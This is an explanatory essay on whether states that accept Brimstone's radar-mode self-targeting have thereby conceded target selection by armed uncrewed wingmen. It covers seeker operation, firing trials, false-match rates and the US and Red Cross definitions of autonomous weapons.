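# Brimstone, SPEAR and uncrewed wingmen: does accepting self-targeting missiles concede that machines may select targets?

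## The missile, the wingman and the argument from precedent

Brimstone is an air-launched missile made by the European company MBDA for destroying tanks and other vehicles. The Royal Air Force (RAF) has had it in service since 2005. In laser mode, which came with a later upgrade, a person picks out one vehicle and keeps a laser on it, and the missile homes in on the reflected light. In radar mode, the crew assign only an area of ground, and the missile uses its own radar to find something there that matches an armoured vehicle and guide itself into it. Some anti-ship missiles work similarly. These weapons attracted little public argument for years, but they now matter to a dispute about armed uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters. If states already accept a missile that selects its own target, it is not obvious on what grounds they could object to an aircraft that does the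 same.

### Two cases

Suppose that intelligence places a column of tanks in a valley that the pilot cannot see into. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a set of slides that an RAF squadron's weapons leader showed to an American audience, lists the settings loaded into Brimstone before launch: a target position, the distances at which the search starts and stops, a self-destruct distance and a mode of attack. These settings define a search box, and the missile may look for and accept targets only inside it. The pilot releases the weapon and turns away. If there are four tanks in the box, the missile's sensor and software determine which one it hits. Justin Bronk, who studies air power at a London defence institute, says in RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots* that Brimstone can "go and find and kill tanks" in the grid that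 its operators assign.

In the other case, a fighter pilot sends an uncrewed jet to patrol the same valley for half an hour and attack any armoured vehicle there. The jet's sensors detect several vehicles, its software classes some of them as tanks, and it releases a missile at one. The pilot has chosen the place, the period and the type of target, but has never seen the tank.

Described this way, the two cases look very alike. In both, people choose the area and the type of object, and a machine selects the target, meaning the particular object to attack. But a person made the release decision for the missile, launching that weapon at that moment into that place, whereas the jet times its own shot. Much of the dispute is about how much this difference matters.

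Another difference is that the missile has been used in combat, while a wingman that chooses its own targets is hypothetical for now, since British and American officials describe aircraft that pilots direct.

### Seekers, lock-on and the steps of an attack

A seeker is the sensor and processor in a missile's nose that find and follow a target. The sensor may be a radar, an infrared camera or a laser detector, and the processor turns its signal into steering commands. A simple seeker follows whatever it is pointed at. A more complex one compares its readings with a target profile, the set of readings that the weapon treats as a valid target. Some also map their surroundings. The UK government's *Cruise missile of the future completes firing* reports that SPEAR, a miniature cruise missile meant for Britain's F-35B fighters, navigated to the target on its own in a trial in Sweden, then used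 its radar seeker to map the target area.

Fire-and-forget means that the missile needs no further guidance from the launching aircraft after release, so the pilot can escape. Marsh (2014) points out in *Defining the Scope of Autonomy*, a brief for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, that some fire-and-forget missiles fly to preset coordinates while others look for targets. The term describes the pilot's workload after launch and does not specify who chose the target, though people often read more into it. The word "autonomous" has been used similarly. Mulholland put "Autonomous / Fire and Forget" on a single line of the RAF's requirements, directly under "Minimum Crew Workload", years before anyone campaigned against autonomous weapons. Reading a concession about machine decision-making into that line would be a mistake, although the missile it describes does select targets.

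Lock-on is the moment the seeker begins to follow a particular object. In lock-on before launch, this happens while the missile is still under the wing, so the crew can check that the seeker has the right target. In lock-on after launch, the seeker finds the target in flight. Radar mode has to work this way against an unseen column, because the seeker has nothing to follow at release. The RAF, in wording reproduced by the reference site Think Defence, makes a related distinction between a direct mode, in which the pilot selects the target with an onboard sight, and an indirect mode, for targets the attacking aircraft cannot see. In the indirect mode, according to the Washington think tank CSIS, the missile has instructions to search a designated "kill box".

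A missile that locks on after launch has not necessarily selected its own target. A laser-guided weapon can leave the aircraft before its seeker detects any reflected light, then lock on in flight to the vehicle that a soldier on the ground is marking. A count of self-targeting missiles that includes every lock-on-after-launch weapon will therefore be far too high.

American air doctrine breaks an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means detecting that something is there, fixing means establishing where and what it is, and targeting means deciding whether to attack it and with what. In laser mode, people carry out the whole sequence. The trade publisher UST Media describes an operator in control from the selection of the target to impact. In radar mode, much of the sequence happens twice. People first carry out a coarse version: intelligence finds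 a column, staff fix its position, and a commander judges it worth attacking. After release, the missile carries out a fine version in a very short time. Its radar detects objects in the box, its processor compares each with the stored profile and rejects cars, buses and buildings (the RAF's own account, quoted by Marsh), and the seeker tracks one object until the warhead reaches it. The disagreement over precedent is about this fine version.

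### Who authorises a wingman's weapons

An uncrewed wingman is a reusable uncrewed combat aircraft that works under the direction of a crewed fighter's pilot. The American term is "collaborative combat aircraft". The defence publisher Janes notes that people in Britain often use "autonomous collaborative platform". The Royal Air Force's *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* of 2024, however, uses that term more broadly, to include cheap aircraft for a single mission. It also marks the phrase "loyal wingman" as outdated. Loitering munitions and remote carriers fall between the missile and the wingman. A loitering munition circles while waiting for a target and destroys itself in the attack. "Remote carrier" is a European term for an uncrewed aircraft, sometimes expendable, that accompanies a fighter with sensors, jammers or weapons.

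Uncrewed wingmen have moved quickly from concept to hardware. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that the US Air Force has ordered two types into production and wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032. Both types have now fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, and Turkey and Australia have made similar test shots with their own aircraft. Britain announced its StormFighter programme in July 2026. That month, in *Defence Secretary Wes Streeting MP, keynote speech at AGF Defence Summit*, Streeting promised uncrewed jets that carry missiles and fly "five at a time and 500 miles ahead of the Typhoon pilots controlling them". He said a demonstrator would fly in 2027 and the jets would enter service by the end of the decade.

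The word "controlling" can refer to different degrees of control. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed an uncrewed FQ-44 in flight. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes the pilot as a "quarterback" who gave "high-level directives", so the pilot does not fly the wingman by hand. On present American accounts, however, a person appears to decide what the wingman shoots. Before the YFQ-42A's live shot, the Air Force flew it with inert missiles to check, among other things, that the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, told a conference on 1 December 2026 that the sensor data must reach "the individual that's responsible for making lethal decisions".

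Cropsey, though, worried that this person already has too much to take in. Cropsey proposed an interface so simple that the decision becomes intuitive, and did not propose handing the decision to the aircraft. Still, an overloaded pilot is an obvious reason for somebody else to propose it. The Royal Air Force already wants some of the necessary technology, including platforms that carry out assigned tasks "without continuous human control" and perform automatic target recognition on board. Neither objective amounts to permission to select and attack, since an aircraft can recognise a tank and then wait for a pilot's approval. But an aircraft with both abilities would need little more than a change in its rules to become the wingman of the second case.

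An uncrewed wingman may also carry the missile. In July 2026, MBDA and the American drone maker General Atomics agreed to fit SPEAR to the Gambit 6, a collaborative combat aircraft (D'Urso, 2026, *GA-ASI and MBDA Partner to Integrate SPEAR on MQ-9B and Gambit 6*). When an uncrewed aircraft launches a missile that searches for its own target, the question of who selects the target arises for both the aircraft and the missile. A pilot's approval of the launch would settle it only for the aircraft.

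### Three rules of the law of war

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to make sure that the target is military, as Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* explains. They must also choose means that spare civilians, and call the attack off if they turn out to be wrong. All of these duties fall on people. A crew can easily fulfil them before release if the target is a tank in empty desert. If the tank stands beside a school, a match with the target profile establishes at most that the object is a tank, and the comparison does not take the school into account. The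 crew must therefore have judged the whole search box in advance, including whatever might drive into it.

### The precedent argument

The claim that ties the two cases together is the precedent argument. It has four steps.

1. In radar mode the missile, not a person, selects the vehicle that it hits.
2. States have accepted this as lawful and proper.
3. A wingman that selects targets within limits that people set does nothing different in kind.
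4. So states have already conceded the principle.

"Selects" in the first step means only that the machine's processing, and no human choice, determines which object the weapon strikes. It doesn't imply deliberation. The third step depends mostly on the words "in kind". Everyone agrees that a wingman flies for longer and over more ground than a missile, but a defender of the argument can call that a difference of degree. The phrase about limits also matters. UNA-UK, a British association that campaigns on United Nations matters, lists some of the conditions that are widely treated in international discussions as necessary for meaningful human control. People must control how long a system operates and over what area, and must understand the target profiles it uses. A short radar-mode flight into a tight box, against a profile the crew understand, could plausibly meet these conditions. The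 third step depends on the assumption that people can bound a wingman's patrol well enough to meet them too.

The argument is used for two opposite purposes. The more familiar is to defend armed autonomy as nothing new. In late May 2026 Al Carns, speaking as Britain's armed forces minister, said that there must be a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in each decision to attack, but that Britain must be able to remove that person when necessary. Carns added that some British weapons already had significant autonomy, "where missile systems can fly forward and identify targets and strike them", and insisted that the position was consistent with existing policy. The Financial Times reported the remarks in *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Carns named no missile and did not spell out the steps of the argument. Taken strictly, the remark about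 missiles contains the first step and part of the second. It defends armed autonomy only if the listener adds the third.

The comparison predates the political debate. Before the RAF's Typhoon fighters carried Brimstone, UST Media compared the missile to an imaginary armed quadcopter and observed that both could search for and eliminate targets that met predefined criteria.

The comparison can also be used against the missile. Marsh took the definitions of a fully autonomous weapon that campaigners for a ban were using in 2014, in essence a machine that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, and concluded that Brimstone met them. The definition Watts uses in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a parliamentary inquiry, is also broad, covering any weapon that uses machine autonomy to select targets and apply force without immediate human control. A treaty worded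 this way must either cover missiles already in service or exempt them by name. Marsh did not demand that Britain scrap Brimstone, but warned campaigners that governments are reluctant to give up weapons they already own, and that an exemption might be pragmatic but would be a loophole. Someone who objects to machine selection as such has less room for pragmatism and will say that the missile should have faced regulation from the start.

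Both camps need the first and third steps. They disagree about how much weight to give the acceptance in the second. A minister sees it as a considered judgement that states have tested in practice, while a campaigner can call it a habit that formed before anyone was paying attention. The similarity between missile and wingman cannot settle this disagreement, because it shows only that the two should be accepted or rejected together.

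Anyone who wants to keep the missile and refuse the wingman has to reject at least one step of the argument. One objection to the first step is that the crew chose the target when they chose the column, and the missile merely distributes the hits. An objection to the second is that acceptance has been narrower than it sounds. Marsh notes that the rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to monitor each attack up to impact, and Britain added the laser seeker for that reason. Breeze (2023), in *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence*, finds existing law sufficient for long-serving systems such as Patriot air-defence missiles and the Phalanx ship-defence gun, but on the basis that a human operator decides or authorises, which is less than the precedent argument requires. The objection to the third step is that a wingman spending half an hour over a valley has to make decisions that a missile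 in flight never does, including whether to fire at all.

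## How Brimstone finds and chooses a target

The RAF wanted a missile that could find tanks by itself because, in a war with the Soviet Union, it expected to face far more tanks than its aircrew could attack one at a time and survive. Pilots had to drop the RAF's main anti-armour weapon, the BL755 cluster bomb, within range of the guns and missiles that travelled with Soviet columns. In 1981 the Ministry of Defence endorsed a requirement for a longer-range weapon. According to the history on Think Defence, RAF analysts assumed that the war would end in NATO's defeat or the use of nuclear weapons before Britain could train new aircrew or get new aircraft. The existing crews would have to fly repeatedly, so each needed to destroy several vehicles in one pass and get home.

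The government stopped funding the project in 1990 and revived it after the Gulf War of 1991. The revised requirement was for a completely autonomous weapon that worked by day or night in any weather and that a pilot could release from a safe distance at supersonic speed. Some rival designs were dispensers that scattered self-guiding bomblets over the target area. Think Defence attributes Brimstone's win in 1996 to a single consideration, the survival of the aircraft and its crew. Mulholland closed the RAF's 2006 briefing by citing Air Chief Marshal Sir Jock Stirrup's point that destroying one Soviet tank would once have taken 21 Jaguar bombers, while one aircraft with Brimstone could now destroy a dozen tanks.

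The RAF accepted machine selection of targets so that the pilot could turn away early. It was also planning for an unusually simple battlefield. It expected the enemy to be on the far side of a front line, where a missile fired in that general direction would find tanks "in circumstances that would certainly be hostile", as UST Media puts it. The seeker had to tell tanks from trees and lorries, but telling soldiers from civilians was probably a minor concern because the planners expected few civilians among Soviet armoured divisions.

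### One shot in radar mode

Before launch, the crew load the mode of attack and the settings that define the search box. The target position can come from the aircraft's own sensors or from someone elsewhere. The missile does not look for targets until it has flown a set distance, so, according to the trade site Army Technology, it can safely fly over friendly troops on the way.

After release, the missile climbs or descends to its cruising height. *The Who, What, Where and When of Radar Targeting* (Alabaster and Lewis, 2005), a talk prepared by two Cranfield University radar specialists for a NATO workshop, puts this height at about 300 metres. The missile steers by inertial navigation, working out its position by adding up its own measured accelerations and turns from a known starting point. At this stage, its radar only measures the ground below so that the missile can follow the terrain,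 and the missile is not selecting a target.

From the start-search point, the missile's 94-gigahertz radar sweeps the ground ahead and to each side of the flight path. It scans a strip of ground across the missile's track that moves forward as the missile flies, a method described in Mulholland's slides as a "push-broom". The software compares the echoes with its stored target profiles and continues past anything that does not match. According to Think Defence, it can tell a tank from a truck, a building, a tree or a missile launcher.

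MBDA has not published Brimstone's algorithms, but the general method is publicly known. Engineers conventionally set the values in a target profile while developing the weapon, according to *Close Integration of Weapon and Targeting Sensors*, a paper by Britton, Manchanda and Salmond from the British defence research company QinetiQ. Alabaster and Lewis describe the usual stages of recognition. The software first picks out patches brighter than their surroundings. It may then discard those of the wrong size or shape, and it compares the rest with templates. Trees and buildings can complicate the first stage because they also give bright echoes.

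Once the software has accepted an object, it chooses a point of impact to suit that type of target. On a tank this seems to be the turret ring, where the turret joins the hull. Alabaster and Lewis noticed from videos that the radar-guided version of the American Hellfire missile struck there, and suggested that this was because the joint reflects radar very strongly and is a weak place in the armour. A Boeing engineer described a radar-only Brimstone shot, fired from an Apache helicopter in the company's 2016 tests, that hit a tank's turret ring.

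Alabaster and Lewis estimated that the seeker could detect a tank at about two kilometres. Brimstone cruises faster than sound, so it would cover that distance in under six seconds. If the missile passes the stop-search point without finding a match, it flies on and destroys itself at the distance the crew entered. In 2006 the crew apparently could not intervene after release, even if they learned that a bus had driven into the search box, since Mulholland listed a data link among the improvements still to come.

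### Why a three-millimetre wave can separate a tank from a car

Brimstone's radar works at 94 gigahertz, which gives it a wavelength of 3.2 millimetres, about a tenth of a typical fighter radar's. For an antenna of a given size, a shorter wavelength produces a narrower beam. The beam's angle in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. Brimstone's antenna has to fit inside a body 178 millimetres across, so the beam spreads by about one degree, or 18 metres at a distance of one kilometre. With a three-centimetre wavelength, the same antenna would illuminate a patch 170 metres wide at that distance, and the echoes of a tank, the car behind it and a nearby barn would arrive mixed together.

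Eighteen metres is still wider than a tank, so much of the useful detail has to come from range. A radar measures range by timing its echoes. To separate two points close together, it has to transmit across a broad band of frequencies. The smallest distance it can resolve is the speed of light divided by twice the bandwidth. A bandwidth of 500 megahertz, which Alabaster and Lewis use in a worked example, gives 30 centimetres. Brimstone's own bandwidth is not public, though bands this wide are easier to achieve at high frequencies. At that resolution, a vehicle seven metres long, seen end on, produces a profile of about 23 slices, each with its own echo strength, instead of a single blip.

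A tank's profile differs from a car's partly because the tank is longer and has many right-angled corners, around the turret, the tracks and the equipment bolted to the hull, which send radar energy straight back to its source. A car's smooth panels reflect much of the energy away. The seeker also uses polarisation, the direction in which the wave vibrates, which corners and flat plates change differently. Surface texture may help as well. By a standard formula, bumps five millimetres high count as smooth for a ten-gigahertz radar at any angle below 49 degrees, but at 94 gigahertz they count as rough above four degrees, and rough surfaces scatter some energy in every direction. Alabaster and Lewis suspected that texture mattered less in practice than the formula implies.

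Brimstone's radar gives a less sharp picture than an infrared camera would, but smoke, dust and darkness hardly affect it. This was essential because the missile was required to work in any weather. Heavy rain weakens millimetre waves more than longer radio waves, but the loss is tolerable at a range of a kilometre or two.

The drawback of the short wavelength is that the radar also registers small changes, so the same tank can produce quite different echoes with its hatches open, with tools strapped to the outside or from a slightly different angle. In work that Alabaster and Lewis reviewed, turning the turret just ten degrees away from the stored template made recognition worse. The researchers proposed a template for every 20 degrees, or 18 turret positions for one type of tank, but Alabaster and Lewis thought this was probably too few for millimetre waves.

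They reported that radar recognition systems across the field regularly classified 80 to 95 per cent of targets correctly in favourable conditions. In realistic battlefield conditions, with vehicles dug in, partly hidden or parked close together, the results were "not much better than random chance". They concluded that software to assist a human operator was the most realistic and most desirable goal for a single radar. They gave this talk in May 2005, two months after Brimstone entered service, and in it they called Brimstone's seeker highly sophisticated.

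Those percentages describe research systems, not Brimstone. Some of those systems had to tell as many as 30 types of vehicle apart, while Brimstone only needs to separate armoured vehicles from everything else. The figures are also more than twenty years old, and recognition software has improved greatly since. The talk does establish that performance depended heavily on the scene. A good result against tanks in the open on a desert range was weak evidence of how well a system would recognise tanks in a village. The RAF seems to have known this, because Mulholland's list of future work included new seeker algorithms for urban environments.

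### Point, column and area attacks

The mode of attack determines how a salvo divides up its targets. Mulholland's slides describe three modes, and they leave different amounts to the missile. (The RAF counts a launcher with three missiles on it as one "weapon", and a Tornado could carry four.)

In a point attack, the crew choose how many missiles to fire, and all of them search the same area around one position. In a direct attack, the seeker only has to find the tank the pilot has already selected. In an indirect attack, if two tanks are near the position the crew entered, the missile determines which one it hits.

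A column attack uses three or six missiles, which fly down the same corridor towards a line of vehicles. Each missile engages the nth target, where n depends on the number of weapons and the order of release. For example, one missile might take the first valid vehicle its radar comes across, another the second and another the third. The crew settle this rule in advance, and each missile applies it by counting. They know that some missile will attack the third valid vehicle, but not which vehicle that will be, because that depends on how the column is arranged by then and on what the software counts as valid. If one missile's software wrongly rejects the second tank, its count is off by one and it may go for a tank that another missile is already attacking. If the software wrongly accepts a lorry, it counts the lorry as a target.

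For an area attack, the crew fire between three and twelve missiles at a single target point. Each missile then calculates its own search area from the target position, its weapon number and its place in the release order. The crew specify less in this mode than in any other, because they set neither the individual search areas nor the vehicles to be hit. But the formula for the search areas is fixed, so anyone who knew it could work out before launch where every missile would search. Only the choice of vehicle within each area depends on what the radar detects.

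Army Technology adds that the software includes rules that make two missiles less likely to hit the same vehicle. Since the missiles of 2006 seem to have had no data link, they must have done this through the numbering and the separate boxes. Twelve missiles over a valley each followed their own instructions and didn't cooperate in the way people now imagine a swarm of drones doing.

### Laser, combined and radar guidance

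The RAF later added a laser seeker, which gave the crew a choice of guidance. *Brimstone* (2023), a datasheet from the manufacturer MBDA, lists three modes. Mode 1 uses the laser against static targets that reflect little or no radar. Mode 2 combines laser and radar against fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings. Mode 3 uses radar, and MBDA describes it as "fire-and-forget simultaneous target engagement".

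When Brimstone combines laser and radar guidance, a person still selects the target. In a 2013 test that CSIS describes, the missile acquired a vehicle moving at 70 miles an hour by the laser light reflected from it, then switched to its own radar for the final approach. Those last seconds were as automatic as in radar mode, but the radar only tracked the vehicle that a person had chosen. Radar tracking is useful because a laser spot can slip off a fast target or disappear behind a building. The laser provides the "Operator-In-The-Loop capability to meet restrictive rules of engagement" that an earlier datasheet, MBDA (2017), advertised.

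Britton and colleagues proposed another way to let a person choose the vehicle, without a laser. They expected tighter rules of engagement to require a seeker to attack one nominated object, whereas older seekers attacked any valid target. Brimstone's radar mode, as publicly described, also attacks any valid target. Under their proposal, the missile would receive a map of everything surveillance had detected in the area, with one object marked as the target. The seeker would make its own map on arrival, and software would calculate how likely each object in one map was to correspond to each object in the other. In a demonstration with radar images, the method correctly picked out an SA-8 air-defence vehicle in a scene that also contained a T-72 tank, a Scud launcher and other vehicles. It also produced a measure of confidence, so commanders could forbid an attack below some threshold.

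The table lists the differences between versions that affect how they find a target. It draws on Think Defence and, for Brimstone 3, on Janes.

| Version | RAF service | Changes in guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Brimstone | March 2005 | Radar seeker only |
| Dual Mode Brimstone | December 2008 | Adds a laser seeker; crew choose laser, radar or both in the cockpit |
| Brimstone 2 | July 2016 | Better laser and combined guidance against weakly reflecting targets in clutter |
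| Brimstone 3 | Cleared for the Protector drone by October 2026 | Keeps the Brimstone 2 seeker; new motion sensors and autopilot, more memory and processing power |

Every version has kept the radar mode, and Think Defence notes that each has only added capability. The library of targets has also grown. In 2006 it covered tanks, armoured personnel carriers, self-propelled guns and air-defence vehicles, and the RAF was already working on adding boats. Software therefore partly determines which types of object a Brimstone will attack, and the RAF can change those types without buying a new missile.

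Range has grown too, though the true figures are classified and published ones run from 8 to 60 kilometres. A longer range affects target selection because the position the crew enter goes out of date during the flight. A column driving at 30 kilometres an hour moves about 170 metres in 20 seconds and more than 800 metres in 100 seconds. Unless the position is updated in flight, a missile fired from further away needs a larger search box, which is more likely to contain something nobody planned for.

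### What the firing trials measured

Mulholland reported that the RAF fired 22 missiles in its service evaluation during 2005 and that 21 hit. The trials covered every attack mode, stationary and moving targets, and both single shots and salvoes. Think Defence instead counts 30 hits from 31 missiles fired at the China Lake range in California in October 2005, against targets that included T-72 and M60 tanks, self-propelled guns and personnel carriers.

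The two counts probably overlap. Both contain one miss, and the October firings fall within the year that Mulholland was describing. Mulholland also mentioned acceptance trials that year, and Army Technology refers to "batch" trials, which normally check samples from the production line. If nine missiles were fired in those trials and all hit, adding them to the RAF's 22 would give 30 hits from 31, but no source confirms that the figure was reached this way. Adding the two counts together to get 51 hits from 53 may therefore count the same missiles twice.

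The observed hit rate, 21 from 22, is 95 per cent, but so few shots leave the true rate uncertain. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 77 to 99.9 per cent. If the true chance of a hit were only 77 per cent, 22 shots would still produce 21 or more hits about one time in forty. With 30 hits from 31, the interval narrows slightly, to between 83 and 99.9 per cent. These figures treat all the shots as equivalent, which they were not. The 22 missiles were divided among three attack modes, and too few were fired in any one mode to say much about it.

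In the China Lake firings, according to Think Defence, pilots designated targets either with the head-up display, after recognising them by eye, or with a targeting pod. In these direct attacks, a person had already selected the tank. The firings show that the seeker could find a tank near where a pilot had pointed, but they are much weaker evidence about a missile that searches a valley no one can see into. None of the published totals separates direct attacks from searches of that kind.

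Later trials are even less informative about radar mode. In October 2013, all five Brimstone 2 missiles fired hit moving vehicles, some of them on cluttered roads, according to Defense Mirror's *MBDA Successfully Test Upgraded Brimstone Missile* (2013). According to CSIS's account of the same campaign, the laser acquired the target. In February 2016 the RAF fired eleven more, some with radar-only guidance and some with combined guidance. One missed at very short range because it did not have time to acquire its target. That kind of seeker failure is fairly harmless on a test range, and it is different from accepting the wrong vehicle.

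### The boats that were not hit

MBDA gave the best public demonstration of radar mode off the west coast of Scotland on 29 May 2013. With one press of a button, it launched three missiles in less than a second from a platform at sea, at five boats representing a formation of small attack craft. *Brimstone Sea Spear Strikes Surface Targets In Salvo Test* (Carey, 2013) reports that four of the boats were moored and one was moving under remote control. Each missile found its own target at a range of four to five kilometres, without anyone designating the boats one by one. *MBDA's BRIMSTONE Simultaneously Destroys Multiple Attack Craft In Salvo Firing* (Army Recognition, 2013) reports that all three missiles hit and badly damaged the three leading boats, including the moving one, which was making about 20 knots. Frank Morgan of MBDA told Carey that the test was a chance to show that Brimstone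 "is a discriminate weapon".

The salvo showed that three missiles could divide three targets among themselves, one each. It is much less clear whether it showed that they could tell hostile boats from harmless ones. MBDA later wrote, in a description quoted by Think Defence, that the salvo destroyed three vessels inside a "kill box" while "causing no damage to nearby neutral vessels". Neither Carey nor Army Recognition, writing in 2013, mentions any neutral vessels, and both describe all five boats as attackers.

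Neutral vessels do appear in accounts of another trial. In spring 2014 an RAF Tornado fired two missiles at fast boats off Wales. One sank its target very close to three neutral vessels without harming them, according to Naval Today's *MBDA Demonstrates Dual Mode BRIMSTONE Missile* (2014). But those missiles used laser and radar together, so a person had picked out the boat. MBDA's later description may have combined the two trials, or there may have been neutral boats in 2013 that accounts from the time didn't mention.

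Even if there were, they could have survived for any of three reasons. The software may have examined and rejected them. They may have been outside the box, where the missiles would not have attacked any boat, whatever it looked like. Or there may have been too few missiles, since three missiles cannot hit more than three boats, and two of the supposed attackers were also unharmed. Only the first explanation would be evidence of how well the seeker distinguishes targets from other boats, and MBDA has not released the details needed to tell which explanation is correct.

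Recognising the type of target is also weaker evidence that it is military when the target is a small boat rather than a tank. Hardly any civilians drive a T-72, but civilians all over the world own Boston Whalers and Zodiacs, both of which were on Mulholland's list of naval test targets. An armed Zodiac and a Zodiac full of divers could look much alike on radar. With small boats, avoiding civilians therefore depends almost entirely on whether the crew were right about who was in the box.

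### The missing false-match rate

The trials measured how well Brimstone hits valid targets, which is a separate ability from leaving everything else alone. A seeker that accepted every large metal object would score perfectly on a range where the only such objects are tanks. Testing whether it leaves other objects alone would require the false-match rate, which is the share of all the cars, buses, tractors and buildings under the radar's path that the software accepts as valid targets.

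Britton and colleagues treat the rate of false target declarations as one of the two conventional measures of a seeker's performance, alongside the probability of detecting a real target. They call their own algorithm's rate "respectable" without giving a number. If designers loosen the criteria so that the seeker misses no camouflaged tank, it will accept more things that are not tanks. Brimstone's developers must have chosen some balance between missed targets and false ones, and the RAF presumably knows what it is. Neither the RAF nor MBDA appears to have published it for any version of the missile.

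A small error rate can still matter if the box contains many civilian vehicles. Suppose there are 20, and the software has a one per cent chance of wrongly accepting each of them, independently of the others. It then has an 18 per cent chance of accepting at least one. If the error rate is one in a thousand, that chance falls to two per cent. Even a poor seeker is safe if there are no civilian vehicles in the box, which is roughly the situation the RAF had in mind in 1981, when it expected to be attacking Soviet tanks.

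The evidence would not be very hard to collect. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the false-match rate is below one per cent, a tester would need to run the seeker against about 300 varied civilian vehicles with no false matches. An aircraft could carry the seeker over ordinary traffic and record what the software accepts as a target, without firing a missile.

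## What counts as selecting a target

The precedent argument starts from the claim that in radar mode the missile, not a person, selects the vehicle it hits. People who agree about what the missile does at every stage of its flight still disagree about this claim, because they mean different things by selecting a target. The claim is false for most sensible uses of the missile under the American government's definitions, but plainly true under the definitions campaigners use.

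### Type, area, object and point of impact

A person or a machine has to settle four things before a guided weapon can hit anything: the type of object to attack, the area to search, the individual object, and the point on it where the warhead should land. In Brimstone's laser mode, a person looks at one vehicle and marks it, which settles nearly all of these at once. In radar mode, engineers and aircrew settle the type through the target profile, and the crew settle the area when they enter the search box. Software then settles the individual object and the point of impact.

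The dispute over Brimstone is about the choice of the individual object to strike. Everyone accepts that people set the target type and area in advance. Choosing the point of impact is not usually considered target selection, because the missile destroys the same tank and probably kills the same crew whether it strikes the turret ring or the engine deck.

A crew firing Brimstone at a column of tanks chooses the column, but the missile's software has to work out which objects in the search area belong to it. It is therefore only half right to object that the missile merely distributes the hits among vehicles the crew have already chosen. A gunner who shells the same column doesn't choose which tanks are hit either, but nobody concludes that the shells chose, because a shell lands where the gun and the wind send it, whatever is there. Brimstone changes course because its software has classed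 a set of radar echoes as a tank. If a bus were standing in the same place, the shell would hit it, while the missile should fly on.

Suppose the box contains six tanks and a bus, and the crew fire three missiles. The software has to leave the bus alone and settle on three of the tanks. The law permits an attack on any of the six, so which three it settles on makes little legal difference, though it matters enormously to the tank crews. Telling tanks from buses is a much more serious task, because mistaking the bus for a tank would be a disaster, yet arguments about who selects the target tend to dwell on the choice between one tank and another.

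### The American definitions

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense policy better known as Directive 3000.09, gives the most detailed official definitions. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous one is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group must be discrete, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks", and not a general class of targets or a particular model of tank.

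The glossary defines target selection as the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". By this definition, an officer who identifies a column of tanks has selected the target, even if software later determines which tank each missile hits.

A separate clause classes fire-and-forget and lock-on-after-launch missiles as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability that the only targets within the seeker's acquisition basket" are those the operator selected. The acquisition basket is the region in which the seeker can detect and lock on to a target. A crew that knows of one column in an otherwise empty valley, and draws the search box tightly around it, would be using a semi-autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of the US Congress, shortens this to missiles that deliver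 effects to "human-identified targets". This summary omits the possibility, which the reference to probability allows for, that the missile finds something the operator did not select.

The clause does not specify how high the probability must be. It also refers to what is in the basket "when the seeker activates", which suits a missile that looks at one patch of sky or sea, but Brimstone's radar sweeps forward over the ground. The patch in view when it starts searching may be empty sand, so a sensible application of the rule would have to consider everything that could be in the whole search box during the search.

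A more basic difficulty is that the two main definitions overlap. One depends on what a weapon *can* do and the other on what people *intend* it to do. In radar mode, Brimstone fits the first because it can select and engage a vehicle without further intervention. It also fits the second if its crew intends it to hit only the column they have identified. The directive expressly covers "guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection". In its flow chart for deciding which weapons need senior approval, intention takes priority, so a weapon intended only for semi-autonomous use does not need that approval. Brimstone's laser mode would fall outside the directive altogether, because the directive exempts munitions that an operator guides by hand and gives laser-guided ones as an example.

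These definitions are not limited to missiles. A semi-autonomous weapon may prioritise targets and even time its own shots, as long as an operator retains control over which targets or groups to attack. An uncrewed wingman that a pilot sends against a particular column could therefore be semi-autonomous too. This similarity supports the precedent argument less than it may seem to, because if a person selected the target in both cases, accepting the missile concedes nothing about machines selecting targets.

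Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the 2023 directive kept the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon system. The new text says "operator" where the old one said "human operator", but the meaning is the same because the new glossary defines an operator as a person. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary, concerned that a rapid update might reduce testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether a new text has replaced the 2023 wording. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening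 the existing definitions because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

### The Red Cross and Britain

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Enemark's evidence to a British parliamentary inquiry, treats this 2021 definition as similar to the American one, and the main clauses are close. But the Red Cross adds that after a person launches such a weapon, it strikes in response to what its sensors detect and on the basis of a generalised target profile, so the user neither chooses nor even knows the specific target. The Red Cross has no equivalent of the American term "specific target group". A crew who know which column they are attacking, but not which vehicle the missile will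 hit, have therefore selected a target under the American definitions but not on the most natural reading of the Red Cross's.

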